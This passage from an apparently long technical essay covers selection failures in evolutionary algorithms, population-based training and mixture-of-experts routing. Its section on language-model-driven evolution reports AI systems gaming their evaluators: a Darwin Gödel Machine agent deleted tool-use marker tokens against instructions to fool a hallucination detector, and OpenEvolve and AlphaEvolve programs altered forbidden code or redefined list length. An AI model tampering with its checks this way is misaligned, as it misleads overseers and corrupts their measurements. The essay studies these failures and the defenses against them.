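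On landscapes with no valley or a narrow one, mutation rates evolved close to the optimum, and the populations did slightly better than those with the rate fixed at the optimum. Wider valleys raised the best long-term rate but lowered the rate that evolved, which ended up orders of magnitude too low.

Another experiment tested whether the delay was the cause. On a landscape with a fairly wide valley, programs with the best mutation rate, 0.24, competed against programs with a rate of 0.06. When all the programs started on the lower peak, those with the lower rate took over the population in 24 of 250 runs. When one program with the better rate started on the far side of the valley, so that its descendants did not have to wait for the mutations needed to cross, the lower rate never took over. Although the lower rate won only 24 times, every change of season gives lower rates another chance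 to take over. Each fall in the rate also makes useful mutations rarer, which lengthens the next wait.

This failure is short-horizon selection, as in the greedy selection of training runs. The rule for allotting offspring favoured reliable copying now over improvement later, and no program misled its evaluator. When the researchers controlled the mutation rate themselves, the populations did far better under the same fitness measure. The results on smooth landscapes show that the failure is not inevitable, but designers rarely know in advance how rugged their problem is.

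### Cheats within groups

The score of a bloated program depends only on its own output. When components interact, a component can also raise its score in ways that harm others. In the classic model of group selection, selfish members outbreed cooperators in every mixed group, so cooperation spreads only if groups with more cooperators outgrow the other groups by enough to offset this.

That requires groups to differ, as Powers and colleagues showed in a simulation. Individuals formed random groups, reproduced within them for 30 time steps, and then mixed before forming new groups. After 5,000 rounds, cooperators had taken over the whole population if the initial groups were small, but they had died out if the groups started with more than ten members. If *p* is the fraction of cooperators in the population and *S* is the initial group size, the variance between groups is

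$$\frac{p(1-p)}{S}.$$

With equal numbers of cooperators and cheats, the proportion of cooperators typically varies by about 16 percentage points between groups of 10, but by only 7 between groups of 50. Selection between groups therefore has less variation to act on when groups are larger. In another version, cheats hindered each other slightly more than they hindered cooperators, so some cooperators survived in every group. Grouping then raised the number of cooperators at every group size tested, up to 100.

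A designer can also choose whole groups as parents. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business* (Ladley, Wilkinson and Young, 2011) compared choosing groups with choosing individuals, using 64 simulated players in eight groups. Each player repeatedly played a simple game with every other member of its group. An inherited strategy determined whether it cooperated or defected. Under individual selection, the 32 players with the highest scores survived and bred to replace the rest, and the program then assigned everyone to groups at random. Under group selection, the four groups with the highest total scores survived intact, and their members bred to fill the other four. Each version was run 100 times, with 1,000 generations per run.

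In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn the most in total if both cooperate, but each can gain more by defecting. A lone defector among cooperators earns the highest score in the population. Its strategy therefore spreads under individual selection, but under group selection its group scores lowest and disappears.

Group selection chooses groups by their total score and, as expected, led to higher average scores in this game and in two versions of another, called chicken. But it also produced the highest-scoring individuals. In one version of chicken, a pair earned 11 points in total if only one player defected, with 10 going to the defector, but only 8 if both cooperated. Individual selection kept the defectors who scored 10 and removed the partners who made that score possible. The defectors' descendants then met other defectors and earned less.

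Ladley and colleagues extended the comparison to 14,641 games, covering every combination of four payoffs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Group selection produced higher average scores over a wider range of games. Individual selection did better in a small set where both players gained most by choosing different actions. The rarer action had a higher payoff in these games, so individual selection kept the two actions in balance.

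The comparison changed two things at once. Group selection rewarded total scores and also kept successful groups together, while individual selection reshuffled everyone in each generation. Some of the improvement may come from stable partners. Selecting individuals but leaving groups intact would help to separate the two effects.

Poultry breeders had long selected the individual hens that laid the most eggs, but this produced aggressive birds with high death rates, which limited total egg production. The geneticist William Muir reported in 1996 that selecting the most productive groups of hens instead led to better laying and normal lifespans, as Ladley and colleagues recount.

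The defectors' points and the hens' eggs were real, so neither group deceived an evaluator. The problem was that offspring were allotted according to what each individual gained, regardless of the losses it caused its neighbours. Changing that rule improved the result, even though the measure of success stayed the same.

### Evolution driven by language models

In many newer evolutionary systems, a language model rewrites programs instead of random mutation and crossover, but the code still tends to grow. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) found that repeated prompting tends to make evolved code more complex, which sometimes hurts performance. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) describes a similar problem and reports that limiting bloat made the search more effective.

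This growth may have a different cause from bloat in genetic programming. If a model tends to write longer code whenever someone asks for an improvement, programs will grow even without selection. In the Price equation, this growth would appear in the transmission term. Switching selection off is the right way to separate the two causes. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) does this for chains of such rewrites, but it studies whether programs become more alike, not whether they grow.

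The evidence that programs game their evaluators is clearer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) calls this a frequent failure in experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length. An AI critic caught many common loopholes before a run began, but new ones often emerged during the run.

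*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) documents two cases in OpenEvolve, another system of this kind. The task was to decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. In one case, the evaluator did not check that programs stayed within the budget, so the researchers fixed it and ran the tests again. In the other, a program gained its high score by altering code it was not supposed to change. OpenEvolve did not enforce that restriction, and its default prompt did not mention it. The researchers discarded the program and reported an earlier one.

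The most detailed case comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. The system starts with one agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to edit software. Each new agent is a modified version of an existing one. The system tests it on programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, adds it to an archive of possible parents. The system is more likely to choose parents with high scores and few children.

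After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of software repair tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. It also solved 28.9% of tasks on a different benchmark, Polyglot, compared with the first agent's 14.2%, so the gain did not come only from exploiting one test.

In a separate run, the researchers tried to evolve agents that would stop making up tool use. When its input was very long, the underlying language model sometimes wrote out a test and its results without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agents mark real tool use with special tokens. If those tokens appeared in the model's own text, the model had probably imitated a record of tool use.

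One agent earned the maximum score of 2 after only two modifications to its lineage. It had removed the special tokens, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing. The next best agent, which had made real progress on the problem, scored 1.67. The researchers hid the detection code from the agents and note that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the code.

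That agent gamed its evaluator. The objective was misspecified because the score counted missing tokens as evidence that the agent had not invented anything. The edit also raised only that agent's score, which makes it credit capture, much like H59's false entries in Eurisko. The rule that allots offspring worked as designed, but it relies on scores, so it would favour the cheating agent over the honest one if they had equally few children.

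Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the code that chooses parents, a restriction similar to the protected layer that Lenat added to Eurisko. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that also lets agents rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. This freedom makes it more important to prevent agents from changing how they are scored and how parents are chosen.

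*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a program that cheats to get an inflated score may become the parent of most later programs and pass on its trick. Its system, Vesper, has a separate AI agent inspect the code of each program that passes evaluation, and bars those suspected of cheating from becoming parents. Vesper therefore compensates for a faulty evaluator by changing which programs can reproduce.

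Another approach is to improve the evaluator as the agents improve. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a system that keeps its evaluator fixed during each phase. At the end of a phase, a new evaluator can replace it only if it does better on examples with trusted answers, and the system then discards the old scores. This system outperformed earlier self-improving agents at writing and judging scientific papers and mathematical proofs.

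### Choosing parents by their current scores

Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to which agents should have offspring. The Darwin Gödel Machine is designed on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing agents' scores with the best results their descendants achieved. The correlation, which would be 1 if the two matched perfectly, was only 0.285 on a set of 60 software repair tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot.

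One proposal is to judge an agent by its own test results combined with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 40, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 22 of 40. A has the better individual score, but the rule would favour B because the combined totals are 13 of 50 for A and 26 of 50 for B. Measures based on these combined results had correlations of 0.778 and 0.626 with later success, when agents with more test results were given more weight. Without that weighting, the gap on the repair tasks is much smaller, at 0.512 against 0.406.

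Selecting agents by their current scores causes a milder form of the problem that Clune and colleagues found with mutation rates. It favours good performance now over the capacity to improve later, even when no agent cheats. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this risk by giving every agent in its archive some chance of becoming a parent. Two of its best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, and a version that always modified the latest working agent did worse than the full system.

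Changing the rule for choosing parents seems to help, but the evidence is limited. Starting from the same agent and using 800 test results each, Wang and colleagues' system solved 34 of the 60 repair tasks (56.7%) and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32 (53.3%). On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5% and 27.1%. The new system also chose which agents to test in a different way, so even these small gains may not come entirely from its choice of parents.

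## Does population-based training pick short-term winners?

A coding agent's current score is a weak predictor of how well its descendants will do, and the same problem arises with neural networks that are still learning. Population-based training compares runs partway through training to decide which ones continue, but the run that is ahead at that point may not be the one that would finish best.

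### How the method works

Jaderberg and colleagues designed population-based training to spare developers from choosing a network's settings by trial and error. In a typical version, 20 networks train in parallel for a fixed interval, and the system scores each one on validation data held out from training. Each of the five worst networks copies the weights and settings of a network drawn from the five best, multiplies each copied setting by a random factor, such as 0.8 or 1.2, and trains for another interval.

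With enough computers, population-based training takes about as long as training a single network. It also produces a schedule of settings that change during training, whereas older search methods usually kept one set of values for the whole run.

A toy example from the 2017 paper shows why a schedule can help. Two numbers start at 0.9, and the goal is to bring both to zero. One setting shrinks only the first number, and another only the second. A run that keeps either setting throughout leaves one number at 0.9, but a run that switches settings can bring both to zero.

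### Winning the first interval

Suppose run A gains 3 points in the first interval and then stalls, while run B would gain 1 point in each of ten intervals. After the first interval, A leads 3 to 1, so selection overwrites B with a copy of A. If left alone, B would have caught up after three intervals and finished with 10 points to A's 3.

The learning rate is the standard real example. A high learning rate lets a network move quickly and escape poor solutions, but it also makes the network overshoot, which keeps its score low. Cutting the rate reduces the overshoot and raises the score almost at once, but the smaller steps later keep the network close to the solution it has already found. Over a short interval, the runs that cut their learning rates score best, so selection spreads low rates through the population.

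Random changes do not easily reverse this. If each change multiplies the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.25, undoing a tenfold cut takes at least eleven increases. Each increase is likely to lower the score for a while, so the run may be replaced in the next round of selection.

Population-based training does not always suffer from picking short-term winners. Jaderberg and colleagues reported that it matched or beat heavily tuned schedules for machine translation. But *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, a DeepMind paper, reports a large loss of accuracy when only the learning rate of an image classifier was tuned. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs. Networks trained on a schedule from ordinary population-based training averaged 71.7% accuracy on test images, while a hand-made schedule that kept the learning rate high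 for much longer reached 76.6%.

FIRE PBT, an alternative to standard population-based training, splits the networks into groups with different measures of success. One group competes on current accuracy, as in the standard method. In another, a network scores well if its weights improve quickly when separate "evaluator" networks train them further with the first group's settings. A network with a high learning rate can therefore survive despite poor current accuracy if its weights improve quickly once the rate comes down. The approach assumes that, of two networks with similar accuracy and settings, the one improving faster will finish better.

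The schedule that FIRE PBT found scored 76.5%, almost level with the hand-made one. The developers still wanted accurate classification and changed only the rule for choosing survivors, so the original rule was at fault.

### Comparison with no selection

A fair test of selection is to switch it off and keep the computing power the same. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated robots learning to move. They trained 32 networks at a time and repeated each experiment with seven random seeds. In the control, called random search, the networks kept their randomly drawn settings and never copied each other. In population-based training, selection took place after every million steps. The scores below are for the best network in each population, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

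| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | Population-based training, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | Population-based training, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

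After 50 million steps, population-based training was ahead on three of the five robots, though barely on one. After a billion steps, it was behind on four. Walker2D is similar to the example of runs A and B. Population-based training led early but gained only 48 points over the next 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score.

This is partly because learning rates fell too early. In one Humanoid run, the population stopped improving after 340 million steps. The researchers note that this robot can get stuck in behaviors such as running on one leg, because any change makes it perform worse at first.

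Copying can also do harm when the settings never change. In another test, all 32 networks kept the same default settings, so selection could copy only weights. Population-based training still fell behind independent runs on some robots. Repeated copying concentrates the population in close relatives of an early leader. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, however, copying weights alone beat the independent runs, and performance dropped when the settings could change as well, so the changes in settings seem to have caused the trouble on those two.

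As a remedy, Doulazmi and colleagues divide the 32 networks into four groups, which select every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. Weak networks can also copy stronger ones from other groups. A group takes both weights and settings from slower-selecting groups, but only weights from faster ones. This stops a learning rate that fell too early from spreading to the slower groups. The new method beat both random search and ordinary population-based training on all five robots at both points in training. On Walker2D, it scored 9,545 after a billion steps.

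### Better optimization can make it worse

Several newer variants replace the random changes to copied settings with Bayesian optimization, in which a statistical model of past results predicts which settings will raise scores most in the next interval. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) compared five variants of population-based training and found that the Bayesian ones tend to be greedier.

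*Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning* (Chebykin, 2026), a dissertation that includes the study, gives the details. On a task of classifying pictures of clothing, the Bayesian variant that cut the learning rate fastest led after about 5,000 training steps, and another that cut it somewhat more slowly led after about 10,000. Ordinary population-based training later overtook both, and FIRE PBT, which had started worst, finished first.

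On simulated robots, the Bayesian variants usually stayed ahead to the end, which suggests that early gains predicted later gains better on these tasks. But those runs lasted only 150 million steps, and in Doulazmi and colleagues' experiments, which ran much longer and tuned fewer settings, a Bayesian variant also ended up behind random search. FIRE PBT is not a general solution, because it did poorly on most of the robot tasks and needs about ten times as many evaluations as the other variants.

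Earlier papers had offered a proof that the Bayesian variants approach the best possible final performance. Chebykin traces the error to the order in which the method makes its choices. Let *F<sub>t</sub>* be the score after interval *t*, and let *f<sub>t</sub>* be the gain during that interval. The gains add up to the total improvement:

$$F_T - F_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t.$$

Choosing a whole schedule to maximize this sum would give the best final score. Population-based training instead chooses settings that maximize the first gain, then settings that maximize the second gain from wherever the network has ended up, and so on. In the earlier example, A's gains are 3, 0, 0 and so on, while B's are 1 in every interval. A method that maximizes one gain at a time picks A, whose gains total 3, over B, whose gains total 10. The proof therefore guarantees only that the variants approach the results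 of the schedule that maximizes each gain in turn. Actual populations can do better because some networks that are behind survive each round.

### How long should selection wait?

If selection acts too early, waiting longer might help. Chebykin's dissertation reports tests that divided the same amount of training into 3, 10, 30 or 100 rounds. On the two main image tasks, the Bayesian variants did well with only 3 rounds and tended to get worse with more. The variants that change settings at random improved between 3 and 10 rounds, because they needed more chances to find good values, but they also got worse when selection became very frequent. The robot tasks showed no clear pattern. Papers on the different variants had used from 20 to 200 rounds without discussing the choice.

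The drawback of longer intervals is that bad runs use up computing power for longer and the schedule can change less often. Most of the slower versions that Doulazmi and colleagues tried still beat random search, so the best choice was usually to select less often rather than stop selecting.

Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2026), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, start with an interval of 1% of the training budget. When progress stalls, their method restarts with new settings and doubles the interval. Half of the networks restart from random weights, and the rest restart from the best weights so far, shrunk and with noise added.

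The researchers tested it on eight image and robot tasks, with eight networks in each population. It clearly beat five earlier variants with untuned intervals. When the researchers tried four intervals for each older method and kept the best one for each task, one Bayesian variant scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant and the tuning took four times as much computing power. On four tasks, they also found that keeping the interval constant did substantially worse than doubling it. The best interval also depends on the task. The older variants did best with intervals of 10% or 33.3% of the budget on Humanoid, and 1% or 3.3% on Hopper.

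### Selection on noise

Even with a good interval, noisy scores can make selection go wrong. Suppose 20 runs are equally good, and each measured score has normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Copying that run over the others gains nothing, and its apparent lead disappears at the next evaluation. The population also loses the variety of the runs that were overwritten.

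A network may find a better way to walk by luck during training, and copying its weights preserves that improvement. This is probably why copying alone helped HalfCheetah and Walker2D. A network may also get a high test score by luck, without having improved. Running more test episodes would make it easier to tell these cases apart, but it would not show which run will improve most later.

### Training language models

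Both problems could affect language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) apply the method to reinforcement learning that rewards a model for completing tasks that a program or another model can check. In their main puzzle experiment, they trained eight copies of a small open model, each for 66 hours on four processors, and compared them with eight independent runs that had the same resources.

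The validation set had 229 puzzles, and each model answered every puzzle twice. If the 458 answers were independent, each with a 77% chance of being correct, a model's score would have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The best of eight equally good models would then look about 2.8 points better than it is. The actual overestimate should be somewhat smaller, because all the models faced the same puzzles and some puzzles are reliably easy or hard.

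Xu and colleagues therefore made replacement harder. Only models in the bottom quarter can change. If one of these trails the best model by a moderate margin, it gets new settings but keeps its weights. It copies a stronger model's weights only if it is much further behind. The system also compares models after equal computing time, so a model doesn't rank higher just because it has trained longer.

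The researchers tried carefully tuned starting settings and deliberately poor ones. The table gives accuracy on separate test puzzles over the last fifth of training. The "best" model is the one that did best on the validation puzzles.

| Method | Average of 8, tuned start | Best model, tuned start | Average of 8, poor start | Best model, poor start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.40% | 78.00% | 40.87% | 45.86% |
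| Copying only, settings fixed | 77.73% | 77.76% | 70.07% | 70.47% |
| Full method | 77.59% | 78.12% | 76.40% | 76.74% |

From the poor start, the independent runs improved at first and then deteriorated, while copying from better-performing models prevented most of that decline. From the tuned start, selection raised the average score by about 2 points but hardly changed the score of the best model, which is the one a developer would normally keep. The full method also beat independent runs on average in three other sets of tasks, covering mathematics, programming and the use of software tools.

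These results do not show the old failure. In the puzzle experiment with tuned settings, the learning rate rose early and then fell, instead of falling from the start. The population also kept its lead on test puzzles until the end of training, even though the system typically evaluated models about every 0.4 hours, less than 1% of the run.

But the experiment was not designed to detect short-horizon selection. The independent runs kept their learning rates constant, whereas the problem showed up on ImageNet in a comparison with a good hand-made schedule. Xu and colleagues' main experiments also did not vary how often selection took place. The poor start had too high a learning rate, so lowering it was probably right in both the short and the long run. The newest evidence therefore shows that careful selection can work well for language models, but not whether a less greedy version would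 work better.

### Drift or a poor estimate?

Short-horizon selection uses the current score as a stand-in for the final score, which it estimates poorly. Unlike random error, which has no consistent direction, selecting too early creates a bias towards settings that improve scores quickly. Measuring current scores more accurately would not correct this bias, and results from the Bayesian variants suggest that optimising those scores more effectively can make it worse.

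The Price equation gives different results for current and final scores. Suppose the population contains only runs A and B, and selection after the first interval leaves two copies of A and none of B. With current scores of 3 for A and 1 for B, the covariance between a run's number of copies and its score is +1, so selection appears to be working. With the final scores the runs would reach if left alone, 3 for A and 10 for B, the covariance is −3.5. Without A in the population, the system would have ended with 10 points instead of 3, so A's marginal contribution is −7.

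By that standard, short-horizon selection is internal drift whenever it leaves the final result worse than a fair alternative would. The ImageNet and Walker2D results qualify, since a different selection rule restored performance in both. This failure involves no credit capture, because the early leaders' scores reflected their actual performance. Short-horizon selection causes little or no drift when early gains predict later ones, as they often seemed to in Chebykin's robot experiments.

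Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, describe mathematically when this kind of selection would work. In their model, a network's weights *θ* change quickly and its settings *h* change slowly. If the gap between the two speeds is wide enough, the weights settle into a stable pattern before selection acts. Selection then responds to an average score for each choice of settings:

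$$\bar F(h) = \int F(\theta,h)\,\mu(\theta \mid h)\,d\theta.$$

Here *F* is the score, and *μ* describes how often the settled network has each possible set of weights. Borghi and colleagues prove that, in a very large population, the average settings move towards the best ones exponentially fast if one choice is uniquely best and selection is strong enough.

If selection in the example happened only after both runs had settled, it would compare 3 with 10 and keep B. But real training runs may end long before their weights settle. The settled pattern also depends only on the current settings, but in practice an early cut in the learning rate can determine where a network ends up. The proof therefore describes an ideal that population-based training may not reach within an ordinary budget.

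### When selection shapes an agent's goals

Population-based training can also select the goals that networks learn to pursue. In 2019, DeepMind used it this way to train agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III, and Xu and colleagues note that the method reached human-level performance. Because a win comes only at the end of a match, it gives an agent little guidance about which of its actions helped. Each agent therefore had its own internal reward, which assigned different values to events such as capturing a flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to maximize this reward, while population-based training copied and altered the rewards themselves according to which agents won matches.

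This arrangement limits how far an internal goal can drift from winning. Suppose a random change makes tagging opponents so valuable that an agent neglects the flags. The agent collects more internal reward than before but loses matches, and because selection depends only on wins, a better player's weights and reward values eventually replace its own. The coding agent that deleted the markers of its invented tool use had no such check, because its edit raised the score used for selection.

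Selecting agents by wins does not fully determine their internal goals. A useless goal can persist if it does not make an agent lose matches, and a goal that helps an agent beat the current population might fail against other opponents. The timing problem can also return, because a reward that leads agents to learn a quick trick may produce wins sooner than one that leads to a better but slower strategy.

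The outer measure also has to be right. Xu and colleagues found that 3,070 of the 6,024 sliding-tile boards in one puzzle family had no solution. A model could earn about half of that family's score by always answering "no solution". Selecting on that score could have spread this habit through the population, so they replaced the faulty boards before training.

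## Why do mixture-of-experts routers collapse, and is that gaming?

A mixture-of-experts router can stop sending inputs to an expert that has fallen behind. The expert stays in the model but stops learning, which has much the same effect as when population-based training overwrites a lagging run. In routing collapse, this happens to most of the experts.

### How a router chooses

The usual method is top-*k* routing. For each expert *i*, the router stores a vector *w<sub>i</sub>*, a list of numbers as long as the token's internal representation *x*. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the expert's score for that token:

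$$h_i(x) = w_i \cdot x.$$

The router then keeps only the *k* experts with the highest scores, the set *S(x)*, and turns their scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$r_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j \in S(x)} e^{h_j(x)}} \quad \text{for } i \in S(x), \qquad r_i(x) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This conversion is called a softmax. With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* = 2, the weights are 73%, 27%, 0 and 0.

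The router and the experts learn together by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the model's prediction error. Let *L* be that error, *y* the layer's output and *φ<sub>i</sub>* the parameters of expert *i*, whose own output is *F<sub>i</sub>*. Then the gradient for the expert is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi_i} = r_i(x) \left(\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial \varphi_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}.$$

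The weight *r<sub>i</sub>(x)* multiplies the whole expression, so an expert with a small weight learns little from the token, and an expert outside the chosen set learns nothing.

### The feedback loop

Suppose two experts, A and B, learn equally fast, but A starts 0.2 skill points ahead. In each round, the router divides the tokens between them by applying a softmax to their skills. Each expert then gains 2 points times its share of the tokens.

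| Round | Skill of A | Skill of B | A's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 55% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 60% |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.70 | 69% |
| 4 | 3.87 | 2.33 | 82% |
| 5 | 5.52 | 2.68 | 95% |
| 6 | 7.41 | 2.79 | 99% |

A really is the better expert in every round, so sending it more tokens looks right each time. B falls behind only because it gets less training. This does no harm in the example, because the two experts together gain 2 points per round however the router divides the tokens. Collapse becomes harmful when a single expert is too small to learn everything that two could learn together.

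Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, described this loop in small networks that recognized handwritten digits and speech sounds. The experts that did best on the first few examples got larger weights, therefore learned faster, and came to dominate the others. Every expert in these networks ran on every input, so a low weight is enough to hold an expert back even when it is never left out. The researchers prevented the loop by temporarily blocking any expert whose total weight rose too far above the average.

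### What collapse costs

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* measured how unevenly the experts were used in a language model with 256 of them, four of which ran on each word. The researchers trained the model with and without loss terms that penalized unequal use. Without them, the busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load, or about 28% of all words. The standard deviation of the load was three times its mean. By a common formula for effective numbers, that is as uneven as dividing the work equally among about 25 experts and leaving the other 231 idle.

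The collapsed model had a perplexity of 39.8 on test data (lower is better). The same design scored 35.6 or 35.7 with each of the five balancing settings tested. A balanced model with only 32 experts, which used about the same amount of computation per word, scored 39.7. Collapse therefore raised the large model's perplexity about as much as removing seven-eighths of its experts would.

This is good evidence of internal drift. The model did worse on the external objective than a fair baseline, and a different allocation rule restored performance without changing the design of the experts. But this does not show that the busy experts received their words without contributing.

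According to *Congestion or Temperature?* (2026), routers in newer models still concentrate tokens on a few experts without balancing, so every production model adds some form of it.

But collapse does not always do damage. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a system with seven experts that combines several kinds of input. Changing its router raised the effective number of experts per example from 1.88 to 3.25 but did not significantly change accuracy. The routing figures come from only three training runs. They also measure how widely the router spreads each example, so a router that sends each example to one well-chosen expert would score low even without collapse. Still, the result is a reason not to treat even use of the experts as a goal in itself.

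### Representation collapse

Routing can also distort the tokens' internal representations. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022) later derived this effect in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* for a layer that runs one expert per token.

In such a layer, changing a token's representation affects the output in two ways. It changes what the expert computes, and it changes how much weight the router gives to the result. Gradient descent uses both routes to reduce the error. The adjustment that comes through the router always has the form

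$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\, w_j,$$

where *N* is the number of experts and the *c<sub>j</sub>* are numbers that depend on the token and the error. It is a mixture of the router's own expert vectors, so it can move the representation in at most *N* independent directions. In Chi and colleagues' model there were 32 experts, while each representation had 768 dimensions. Tokens that the router sends to the same expert also tend to move closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart.

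The adjustment that comes through the expert has no such restriction, so the derivation shows a pull towards fewer dimensions, not a complete collapse. To weaken the pull, Chi and colleagues had the router compare tokens and experts in a separate 16-dimensional space and made the scores depend only on the angle between the two vectors. Perplexity fell from 19.02 to 18.72, and the average score on seven multilingual tasks rose from 63.8 to 65.3.

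The change to angles matters for the question of gaming because, under dot-product scoring, an expert can get more tokens just by having a long vector. Doubling the vector's length doubles all its positive scores. Chi and colleagues call this effect undesired, but their tests do not show that it did much harm by itself. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 71.5% when the router ignored length but did not reduce the dimensions, 71.6% when it did neither, and 72.2% when it did both.

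### When equal use becomes unstable

For years, researchers had mainly observed the feedback loop and offered a plausible explanation for it. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (Kiselev, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which the loop should produce load imbalance in a simple model with two experts.

Each expert has a score that rises whenever the router selects it and otherwise decays towards zero. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is now the score of expert *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* its probability of selection, the average change is

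$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = a\,p_i - \gamma\, r_i + b_i.$$

Here *a* is the reinforcement strength, *γ* is the decay rate, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is any outside advantage, such as one from the data. The probabilities are a softmax of the scores divided by a temperature *T*, so a higher temperature makes the router respond less to differences in score. The table above shows this model in discrete steps, with *a* = 2, *T* = 1 and no decay or outside advantage.

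Subtracting one expert's equation from the other's gives an equation for the gap between their scores, *d*:

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = a \tanh\!\left(\frac{d}{2T}\right) - \gamma d + h,$$

where *h* is the difference in outside advantage. The tanh term is the difference between the two selection probabilities. For small gaps it is close to *d*/2*T*, so reinforcement widens the gap at a rate of about *ad*/2*T*, while decay narrows it at a rate of *γd*. If neither expert has an outside advantage, equal use is unstable when

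$$a > 2\gamma T.$$

With *γ* and *T* both at 1, reinforcement of 1.5 lets any early lead fade. Reinforcement of 3 turns even the smallest lead into a stable split of about 93% to 7%, and which expert gets the larger share depends on chance.

The model also explains why collapse can outlast its cause. Suppose *a* is 4 and the early training data favour A enough for it to take over. If the data later become neutral, A still keeps about 98% of the tokens. Data that mildly favour B don't make the router switch either. It switches only when B's outside advantage exceeds about 1.07, and then it does so abruptly. Kiselev simulated a router with these values while slowly raising and lowering the outside advantage, and found that each expert's share of the tokens at a given advantage depended on which expert had been ahead before.

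Real experts learn from data instead of collecting points for being selected, so Kiselev also trained small networks with two experts, one of which ran on each input. In a digit-recognition task, each expert had to pass the image through a layer of four units, too few to handle all ten digits well. When Kiselev added a growing bias towards one expert, use became more unequal and accuracy fell, though a penalty on unequal use largely prevented this. When the experts were wide enough for one to do the whole task, collapse hardly affected accuracy.

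These experiments support the idea that collapse is harmful when experts are small relative to the task. They provide less evidence about how collapse starts, because Kiselev introduced the bias by hand. They also showed that when the router selects only the highest-scoring expert, the other may get no tokens at all, which makes recovery much harder than the smooth equations predict.

### Why neglected experts recover slowly

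An expert that is unused early in training may become useful later, for instance because the rest of the network has changed. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) examines how quickly the router can bring such an expert back into use.

A very small probability is hard to raise for two reasons. The expert has almost no influence on the output, so the error provides only a faint signal about its score. And when the score does rise, a softmax turns the increase into only a tiny change in probability. If *x* is the expert's probability, its rate of change is

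$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)^2\,\Gamma,$$

where Γ is a recovery coefficient that sums up what training currently favours. The behaviour of Γ at small probabilities determines how long recovery takes. If it stays roughly constant, recovery time grows with the logarithm of 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the probability at the start. If it shrinks in proportion to *x<sup>α</sup>*, recovery time grows as (1/*ε*)*<sup>α</sup>*.

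Suppose two neglected experts start with probabilities of 1% and 0.01%, and both have to climb to 50%. The one that starts lower needs about 1.8 times as long as the other in the logarithmic case, and about 93 times as long in the power case with *α* = 1.

With only two experts, a steady advantage for the neglected one leads to the slow case. With more than two, recovery can be faster if training most strongly lowers the scores of the experts with the largest weights. As those scores fall, the neglected expert's probability rises even if it has no advantage of its own.

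Xu and colleagues also prove that if the experts can learn freely and all inputs have the same target, the error shrinks to zero and the router stops changing before any expert's probability reaches zero. But an expert's final probability can still be extremely small. A top-*k* model normally doesn't select such an expert, so the expert gets no training. The proof therefore gives little assurance against collapse in practice.

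To study recovery in a real network, the researchers trained a small language model without load balancing. Each layer had eight experts, two of which ran on each token. They took an expert that the router had been using, lowered its average probability to between 0.5% and 4%, and then trained two identical copies of the model on the same text in the same order. In one copy, they replaced the training signals for the neglected expert and its strongest rival with the average of the two, which removed a difference between them. They did this only for the class of news articles on which the router had used the neglected expert most.

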